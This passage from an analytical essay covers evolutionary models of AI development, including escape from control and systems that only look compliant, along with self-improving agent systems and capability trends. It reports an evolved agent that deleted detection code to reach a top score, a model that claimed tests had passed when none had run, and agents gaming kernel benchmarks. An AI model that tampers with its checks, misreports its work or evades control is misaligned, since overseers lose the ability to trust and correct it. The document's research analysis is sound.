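| Breeders select cows for milk, which doesn't affect how easy they are to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the very advantage that lets people control animals. | Chess programs far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. |
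| Anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, so thousands of people select for different things. | Thousands of farmers also bred crops and dogs without central control, and diverse aims make a single selfish type less likely. |
| Even if developers select for docility, later users may select for virality or for evading filters. | Those users are still breeders, and any harm comes from their intentions. |
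| Some methods are moving towards ecosystems, including programs that rewrite their own code. | People still choose the coding tests that decide which of these programs have offspring. |

The chess example is weak evidence about agents because a chess program can only choose moves and has no opportunity to escape control, whereas an agent with internet access does. Boudry is right that users who select for evading filters are breeders in the technical sense. But the label makes little difference to anyone trying to stop the resulting software, because it will evade filters either way.

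The two sides disagree less about what would happen after an escape. The article warns that imperfect attempts to remove evolving AI would select for the variants best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks some self-copying AI will probably get loose eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A commenter on his essay added that feral dogs still resemble pets more than wolves, so escaped AI might keep much of the docility that people had selected for. It might at first, but resistance to removal would begin to spread as soon as people tried to remove the escaped systems.

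In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding AI can go wrong even while people stay in charge, because as systems become more complex, evaluators will be able to judge only their outward behaviour, or phenotype, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a developer runs 100,000 independent tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system used 100 million times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

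They also mention reports of AI systems copying themselves without authorisation. They say this ability did not evolve but could allow a move to an ecosystem scenario.

In response, Boudry accepted in *What Does AI Want?* that judging only by behaviour is risky, but pointed out that dog breeders had judged dogs that way for millennia. But a dog that turns vicious can hurt only the people near it, while a hidden fault in a popular model exists in every copy.

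Boudry also rejected the claim that deception by AI would serve the AI's own ends. A moth's deceptive markings help its genes to spread, whereas a language model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives a particular user. This is usually true of a single conversation, but training and the market favour deception if deceptive answers earn higher scores or keep customers paying, even if the model has no interests of its own.

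The rest of the disagreement is mostly about urgency. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Boudry replies that precaution also harms people, such as the children who went blind while opponents delayed a vitamin-enriched rice. Both sides nonetheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

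### When a system can become a lineage

A ban needs a test for which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in the same journal, propose checking an AI system and the software around it for five properties:

1. It can replicate or start new instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or parameters persist and pass to later versions.
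3. Something changes them, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
4. Something selects among the versions, such as rewards, tests, sales or success at evading controls.
5. It can act on its environment through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, much as breeders keep pedigrees, covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and reward models. Agents could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke, and would run in an isolated environment and pass shutdown tests before release.

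The letter calls these rules thresholds, but most are prohibitions or requirements, and it doesn't say how many of the five properties should trigger them. An ordinary coding assistant that keeps memories, gets regular updates, competes for customers and can run commands already has four of them. It may also have the first if it starts helper agents, although those stop when the job ends. A useful threshold would have to distinguish such temporary copies from copies that persist, vary and make more copies outside anyone's control. Lineage records could help, since a copy with no record would be a warning sign.

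### How large a penalty on copying must be

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the MIT researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) calculated how strongly people would have to restrict copying to favour AI that serves them.

In their model, a self-directed AI system puts all its resources into copying itself and produces m copies per generation. A compliant system spends a fraction c of its resources on serving people and produces m(1 − c). People can block a fraction π of the copies of any system that they judge to be self-directed. If they never make mistakes, the self-directed type is left with m(1 − π) copies, so compliance spreads faster whenever

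π > c

If serving people uses up 10% of a system's resources, people must block more than 10% of a self-directed system's copies.

Now suppose that people misjudge each type with probability ε. Self-directed systems sometimes escape the penalty, and compliant ones sometimes suffer it. Average growth becomes m[1 − (1 − ε)π] for the self-directed type and m(1 − c)(1 − επ) for the compliant type. Compliance spreads faster when

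π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

With c at 10%, an error rate of 10% raises the penalty needed to favour compliance only from 10% to 12.3%. An error rate of 40% raises it to 42%. At error rates above about 47%, even a total ban on the systems judged self-directed doesn't favour compliance.

So far, harsher penalties are always safer. That changes when Lo and Zhao add two more types. A "display" type remains self-directed but pays a cost to look compliant, and an "escape" type pays a cost to copy itself outside human control. Neither suffers the penalty, while compliant systems still suffer it by mistake. If the cheaper of these two strategies costs a fraction k, compliance beats both only when

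π < (k − c) / (ε(1 − c))

Lo and Zhao give an example in which compliance costs 10%, display 15% and escape 20%, and people misjudge 10% of systems. The table shows each type's growth as a share of m:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
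| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliant systems outcompete the others only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. More errors narrow this range from both ends, and under these assumptions it disappears once people misjudge more than 27% of systems. If looking compliant is easier than being compliant, no penalty works. Better evaluation can then achieve more than harsher punishment, especially if it both reduces mistakes and makes compliance harder to fake.

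Nobody has measured these costs for real AI systems, and Lo and Zhao offer the bounds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their model also assumes that each type passes on its strategy unchanged and that the penalty never varies, whereas real developers can retrain a system or redesign a test. Still, the result shows how breeding can itself lead to an escape, because people who punish hard and judge badly may select for systems that reproduce outside their control.

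The change could take decades. At a penalty of 90%, the display type grows only 3.8% faster per generation than the compliant type. If 1% of systems start as the display type and the rest are compliant, the two types become equally common after about 124 generations. A generation in this model is one cycle of training and deployment, so at four cycles a year this takes 31 years. Developers would have time to respond if they had some way to detect the problem other than the test that the display type passes.

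Removing the penalty brings a different danger, because self-directed systems can outcompete compliant ones once people stop controlling copying. A fully compliant type that gives up 5% of its copies each generation falls to about 8% of its starting size, relative to a self-directed rival, after 50 generations. In the model, compliance lasts only if people keep rewarding it, for example by favoring helpful systems when restoring systems after a failure.

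### Motives and speed are separate questions

Hendrycks predicts that AI systems will become selfish and that they will evolve very quickly, but evidence against one prediction may not count against the other. Whether selection favours selfishness depends mainly on the fitness criterion and on who controls copying. The speed of evolution depends on how long a generation takes and how much each one improves on the last. For example, breeders made chickens grow nearly five times as heavy in 44 years while keeping control of the flock.

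The features that make AI development less Darwinian also tend to make it faster. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is a poor model for AI, partly because variation is designed and rivals share ideas. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite much the same features as reasons to expect AI to outpace biological evolution. They can both be right, so even if AI remains domesticated, which would be reassuring about its motives, that is no reason to expect slow progress.

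A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), quantifies the difference in speed. It models a population in which each individual takes one of two actions and has offspring only if that action suits the current conditions. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if its members take each action as often as conditions favor that action. When conditions change, the population grows more slowly until it adapts.

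Suppose that one action used to succeed half the time and now succeeds 80% of the time. The number of generations needed to cut the loss to a thousandth, at each mechanism's long-run rate, is:

| Mechanism | How behaviour improves | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Better-adapted lineages replace others | 18 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn and pass on half of the needed change each generation | 5 |
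| Agent-directed | Individuals also try ten variants and keep the best before learning | 1 |

The Darwinian figure doesn't include the extra time needed when well-adapted individuals start out rare. If only one in a million has the right behaviour, that behaviour takes roughly another 70 generations to become common. Learning avoids this delay because badly adapted lineages can improve without being replaced.

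Inheriting what individuals learn is not always faster. If individuals pass on only a tenth of the needed change each generation, the Lamarckian population takes 33 generations at its long-run rate. The agent-directed figure is for an easy problem, where a single variant can close almost the whole gap. If no variant can close more than a tenth of it, even unlimited variants only lower the number of generations from the Lamarckian population's 5 to 4.3. All these comparisons are in generations, not time.

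The agent-directed case also requires an evaluator that can identify the best variant. Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

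## 2023 to 2026: AI systems that run the selection themselves

Since 2023, researchers have built working counterparts to the agent-directed case in Lo and Zhao's model. In these systems, a language model writes the variants, a computer scores them, and a program selects which ones to build on. Such a system can run for days without a person judging any single variant. The results give some idea of how much selection can achieve when people set the criterion and a machine makes the individual choices.

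### A shared loop

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs that solve a problem someone has stated. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from university researchers and the company Sakana AI, and AIDE², from the company Weco AI, evolve AI agents. An agent here is a language model together with the code around it, which gives the model tools, stores its notes and controls what it does next. All four systems run much the same algorithm:

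1. Keep an archive of programs and their scores.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring those with high scores.
3. Have a language model propose a change to it.
4. Run the changed program and score it automatically.
5. Store the result and repeat.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics. It compares AlphaEvolve's loop to natural selection but notes that the user typically provides the fitness function. The process is therefore selective breeding in which an automatic evaluator applies the user's criterion.

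These systems differ from older genetic algorithms mainly in the third step, where a language model proposes the changes that older algorithms made at random. Random changes usually break a program, but a language model has learned from a lot of human code what working programs look like, so its proposals run more often and some contain a useful idea. Turing left the job of devising useful changes to the experimenter, and the language model now does part of it.

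People still supply a good deal:

| System | What evolves | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function inside a program | The scoring code, the rest of the program and the language model |
| AlphaEvolve | Whole programs | A description of the problem, a first program, the scoring code and the language models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a coding agent | The first agent, the tests, the language models and the rule for picking parents |
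| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | The first agent, the tasks and their hidden scores, the language models, the budgets and the rule for accepting a change |

Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules led it to valid solutions.

### FunSearch and a million attempts

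*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which first applied the loop to open problems in mathematics. One was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

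The researchers wrote a short program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities. Each prompt contained two earlier functions, the lower-scoring one first, and the language model wrote the next in the series.

To avoid getting stuck on one mediocre idea, FunSearch divided its archive into "islands" that evolved separately. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island.

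In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Its results required on the order of a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs found this set. The method worked because each attempt took little compute and the computer could score it exactly.

On another task, FunSearch evolved a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. The rule was tested on four standard datasets with problems of different sizes, but FunSearch evolved it using only problems of the smallest size. On the dataset with the smallest problems, the rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 5.81% for best fit, a common rule. On the dataset with the largest problems, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%, so the rule's advantage was greater there.

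People also contributed to the search while it was running. FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code it had evolved, noticed that the code treated certain coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total improvement came after the researchers added this restriction.

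Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the method suited problems with a quick evaluator and a score that rewards partial progress. They excluded theorem proving because nobody knew how to give an unfinished proof a useful score.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

AlphaEvolve extended the method from single functions to whole codebases. It uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to suggest better ideas. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found by the system recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

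Gemini models had therefore helped to shorten the training of later Gemini models, which is a small case of recursive self-improvement. An operation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this saved 1% of training time, the operation had taken up only about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and the easiest ones probably come first.

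Saving engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising such an operation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. How much this speeds up a whole laboratory depends on what else its researchers have to wait for.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It found this by evolving a gradient-based search procedure through 15 successive changes.

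Other groups soon copied AlphaEvolve's method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Hanson expected this kind of leakage between competitors to keep any one project from pulling far ahead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improved its users' programs but did not change its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more ambitious design, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helped.

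The system began with one simple coding agent, which ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, another language model read the record of a task that the chosen parent agent had failed and suggested one general improvement. The parent then made that improvement in a copy of its own code. The modified copy, or child, took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code, which about half of the children could.

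The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent with test score a and c working children gets the weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After four children its weight is 0.1, slightly less than the 0.12 of a childless agent that scores only 30%. Weak agents therefore still have a chance of being selected. Twice in the ancestry of the best agent, a child scored lower than its parent but had descendants that outscored every earlier agent. Natural selection would tend to eliminate such a lineage before it recovered.

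Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real faults in open-source software, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always change the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
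| Always change the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. A version in which the agent making the changes stayed the same gained 19, so at most 11 points came from letting better agents make the later changes. This recursive part of the gain is substantial, but the full system's score comes from one run, which cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version without self-modification. Giving weaker agents a chance to have offspring contributed about as much as self-modification.

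The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored almost the same on both. Much of the best agent's drop is probably due to luck, since it was picked from 80 agents by its score on the 50 tasks.

The improvements were ordinary engineering. The starting agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, but a descendant could replace a single passage. Later agents tried a task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt. The language model's parameters never changed, so the system could only make better use of the model's existing abilities.

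Some of these gains carried over to other models and benchmarks, and some did not. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% when Zhang and colleagues switched its language model to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. But the agent evolved on Polyglot, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini during its tests, scored only about one point higher than the starting agent with either Claude model. Perhaps its changes mainly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

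Later systems changed how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, much as dairy breeders judge a bull by its daughters' milk. Other systems let agents edit the procedure that modifies them, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains across several domains to this ability.

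### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that selects agents using a more direct measure of research skill than the ability to fix software. In its inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and a rewrite is kept only if it raises the average grade across a set of such tasks. The grades come from data that the research agent never sees, and the fixed budget prevents an agent from scoring higher by using more resources.

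The system ran for eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. This comparison somewhat overstates what the system achieved, since Weco's agent did the rewriting and the starting agent was a stripped-down relative of it. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

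The final agent also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. One required it to improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. But on two of the four, an agent from the middle of the run outperformed the final one, so a higher grade during selection did not always mean better performance on other benchmarks.

Two changes in the final agent seem especially useful. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a new strategy on the best solution so far. It also keeps a short summary of past attempts instead of rereading them all, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. When spending was capped, shorter prompts allowed more attempts.

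In the main run, Weco's agent proposed every change to the evolving agent, so the run could not show whether better research agents are also better improvers. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they called the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had both Weco's agent and the evolved agent itself work on improving it, with three runs of 50 steps each.

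The evolved agent finished with an average grade of 0.780 and Weco's agent with 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and Weco's agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much to draw a firm conclusion from this difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say that a decisive one would cost too much. This is the most direct test of whether these gains compound. It shows no sign that they do, but it is too small to rule that out.

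### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao offer a way to calculate what such systems gain over plain selection. In their two-action model, they measure how badly adapted a lineage is by its growth regret, the expected logarithmic growth that it loses in each generation compared with the best behaviour. If conditions favour action A with probability p, and members of the lineage take A with probability f, then:

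regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the KL divergence between the distribution that suits the conditions and the lineage's actual distribution. It is zero only when f equals p, and near that point it grows with the square of the difference between them.

Suppose conditions used to favour A 40% of the time and now favour it 60% of the time. A lineage that still takes A 40% of the time has a regret of 0.081, so it grows about 8% less in each generation than it could. Lo and Zhao start with a few individuals that already behave in the new best way, while the rest behave in the old way, and compare how fast the population's regret falls under their three mechanisms. In the long run, regret shrinks like e^(−κt), where κ is the rate and t is the number of generations.

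| Mechanism | What changes in each generation | Long-run rate κ |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only the lineages' shares of the population | 2Δ |
| Lamarckian | Badly adapted individuals also learn, and pass on a fraction λ of the needed change | −2 ln(1 − λ) |
| Agent-directed | They also try n variants and keep the best before learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G |

Δ is the regret of the old behaviour, 0.081 in the example, and also how much faster the well-adapted lineage grows. The twos appear because regret depends on the square of the gap. G is the average gain from search, which depends on the number of variants and on ρ, the largest share of the gap that one variant can close. Each variant closes a random share between zero and ρ, so a low ρ represents a hard problem.

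Search always adds something, so the agent-directed rate is always higher than the Lamarckian one. The Lamarckian rate exceeds the Darwinian one only when:

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, the Lamarckian population cuts its regret to a hundredth faster than the Darwinian one only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap in each generation. If learning closes only 1%, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations.

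For their main example, Lo and Zhao set λ at 10% and ρ at 50%, and let one individual in 10,000 start with the right behaviour. They simulated 200,000 histories and counted the generations needed to reduce regret to a given share of its starting value:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
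| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

These figures quantify the speed-up that Farmer and Belin predicted in 1991. But most of the Darwinian delay occurs while the well-adapted lineage is still rare. When conditions favour A, that lineage grows 1.5 times as much as the other, and when they favour B, it falls back by the same factor. Since A comes up 60% of the time, the lineage gains one such step every five generations on average. Starting at one in 10,000, it needs 29 steps, or 145 generations, to outnumber the rest by nine to one, the ratio required for a 1% regret. If half the population had been well adapted from the start, cutting its regret to a hundredth would have taken 8 steps, or 40 generations.

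### Why more variants help less and less

The table also shows that the benefit of adding variants shrinks quickly. The first variant cuts the time to reach 1% from 22 generations to 6.2. Five variants cut it to 4.1, ten to 3.9 and twenty to about 3.7. No variant can close more than half of the gap in this example, so reaching 1% would take three generations even with unlimited variants.

The gain from search has no such ceiling on the easiest problems, where a single variant might close the whole gap. For n variants, the gain is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Going from 100 variants to 10,000 raises it from 5.2 to 9.8, so a hundred times as much search less than doubles the gain. Breeders who test more candidates in one generation see similar diminishing returns.

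A developer who wants speed above all may still pay for it. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI, which in September 2026 solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and checking it by computer took another 17 hours. The agents shared partial results and built on each other's promising ideas, whereas the variants in the model are independent within each generation. Sharing lets one line of work combine discoveries from many, as recombination does in MacKay's model, so the formula may understate what a large team of agents can gain. FunSearch's designers had set aside this kind of problem three years earlier.

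When resource use matters, a modest number of variants is best. If learning uses one unit of resources per generation and each variant adds 0.05, an agent with λ at 10% uses the fewest resources with nine variants on the easiest problems, five when ρ is 50% and three when ρ is 20%. Searching less is best on harder problems because each attempt achieves less.

The same calculation gives the fastest strategy when the agent must test variants one at a time, so that each test lengthens the generation. Measuring progress in generations rather than hours can therefore exaggerate the advantage of search. AIDE² needed about two hours to grade each candidate, so grading ten in sequence before each decision would have made a generation last most of a day.

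### What the comparison assumes

Lo and Zhao's model leaves out mutation. Its Darwinian population can only select among the behaviours it already has, so it never adapts if no individual starts with the right one. Real populations produce new behaviours, including intermediate ones that could spread sooner. But the model also gives natural selection an advantage, because it supplies some perfectly adapted individuals before the search begins.

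This matters less for AI than it might seem, because the Darwinian case corresponds to choosing among finished models without training them further. Developers have always trained their models and passed on what worked, so they already have the speedup from 145 generations to 22. Any further speedup would come from the drop from 22 to 6.2.

That drop also depends heavily on the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance is uncertain. With one variant per generation, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the whole improvement from 22 to 6.2 comes from variants that are certain to help, not from selection.

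Real proposals are much less reliable. Only 7 of the 99 rewrites in AIDE²'s main run beat the best agent found so far, and about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could no longer edit code. If 7% of variants point the right way, they help as much as in the model, and the evaluator rejects all the others, then testing one variant per generation cuts the time from 22 generations to about 18 at the long-run rate. To get one helpful variant per generation on average, the agent would have to test about 14 variants per generation. Search with unreliable proposals can still speed up adaptation a great deal, but it needs more evaluations and an evaluator that can recognise the rare success.

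The goal also changes only once. If the best behaviour instead moved by a fixed amount each generation, no population would catch up. With the same settings, learning alone would trail the target by about ten generations' worth of change, and learning plus one variant would trail it by about three. A moving target therefore favours search, because slower learners fall further behind.

The fixed goal also matters for forecasts of AI, because it makes progress in the model level off. The population closes the same average share of the remaining gap in every generation, so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Progress never accelerates in the model, because λ, ρ and the number of variants stay constant. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this and leave to later work the case in which better systems are also better at making improvements, which the ignition test was meant to measure.

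### Reaching the wrong target sooner

So far the evaluator has known the right answer. Lo and Zhao also consider one with the wrong target, so that search and learning both move the agent towards a behaviour that isn't the best. They prove three results:

- Regret measured against the evaluator's target falls at the full agent-directed rate, and more variants still make it fall faster.
- The agent's true regret never reaches zero. It settles at the regret of the wrong target.
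- The population as a whole eventually recovers, because a lineage that kept the right behaviour leaves more offspring. Its regret falls at twice the agent's remaining true regret, which can be very slow.

In the running example, the right behaviour is to take action A 60% of the time. If the evaluator's target is 55%, the agent quickly eliminates 94% of its original regret and then stops improving. A lineage with the right behaviour then grows only 0.5% faster per generation than one at 55%. Starting from one in 10,000, it needs roughly 1,800 generations to become equally common, or 450 years at four generations a year.

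With a worse target of 30%, the agent ends up with more than twice its original regret, but the correct lineage catches up sooner, after about 48 generations. Selection on real outcomes therefore removes large errors much sooner than small ones. If the target is 80%, the agent passes through the right behaviour on its way to the wrong one, so its true performance rises and then falls, as happens when developers train too hard against a reward model.

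The recovery also requires that some lineage kept the right behaviour and gains an advantage from it. In the AI market, a developer would have to ignore the faulty test, and its customers would have to notice the difference. If every developer selects by the same faulty test, there may be no lineage with the right behaviour left to spread.

Lo and Zhao illustrate the danger with a variant from a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a long record of earlier work, it sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve agents that would stop doing this.

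To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it used a tool. If the language model wrote those markers in its own text, it was imitating a call. An agent could score at most 2 points, by producing no imitations and using tools every time. During 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented tool calls from the text. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had deleted the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector therefore found no imitations, although the fault remained.

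The search had thus reached the top score without a real repair. This happened even though the detection code was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the test is therefore not enough when the program under test also produces the evidence, though one case is too few to estimate how often this happens.

In AIDE², by contrast, cheating became less common. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents write small programs for graphics chips and scored each program's speed in isolation. They then put the programs into real training runs to see whether the gains remained. The starting agent cheated, meaning its program improved the score but not real use, in 55% of 38 cases. The final agent cheated in 32% and Weco's own agent in 39%, a difference of only three cases. The fall from 55% is considerable, though, and nobody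 had selected for it. Selecting on held-out results may have helped, since an agent that improved only the visible score would have gained nothing in the outer loop.

The final AIDE² agent had also changed its own evaluation, patching a scoring program that crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. This patch fixed a real fault, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's variant disabled a working detector. Both edits could raise an agent's score, and people had to read the code to determine which one was legitimate.

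## 2025 to December 2026: how fast capabilities grow and whether growth feeds itself

The ignition test on AIDE² was too small to show whether gains in AI research compound. AI companies are running a larger, messier version of that test, because their researchers use current models to build the next ones. If this speeds up the work, new models should eventually improve faster. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index both measure the pace of improvement across many developers.

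### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

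The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would complete about 80% of 5-hour tasks and about a third of 54-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold each year if it doubles every seven months, and 10-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

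This progress is fast, and it has accelerated because the doubling time has shrunk, though apparently only once. Epoch AI dates the change to around October 2024, when developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The early 2026 analysis *METR Time Horizons* already estimated growth at tenfold a year, so the doubling time hardly changed during 2026. If AI were strongly speeding up its own development, and nothing offset the effect, the doubling time should have kept falling.

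Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The trend is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who failed a task. A systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. He could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, they would have finished sooner, making recent horizons and recent growth look too small.

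Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025, so this correction makes their later gains look more impressive relative to earlier ones.

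The choice of tasks is a bigger problem, because METR's long tasks have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a doubling time for those tasks.

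### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from over three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so a statistical procedure estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best explain all the scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

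According to Epoch AI, the record on the index rose by 6 points a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterward. There was also a small jump at the release date, where the new trend line was 4.7 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. Progress was then steady for nearly two years.

The latest scores might be the start of another change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to that month's Epoch AI newsletter. This was 5 points above the previous record and 6 above the trend line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The score was almost exactly at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, so a steady trend would produce one this high only occasionally. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it within days. Two models are too few to establish a new slope, and the summer had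 been slow, with no new record between Claude Fable 5 in June and the end of Epoch AI's data in August. According to the Russian news site iXBT (2026), OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only slightly faster than the trend.

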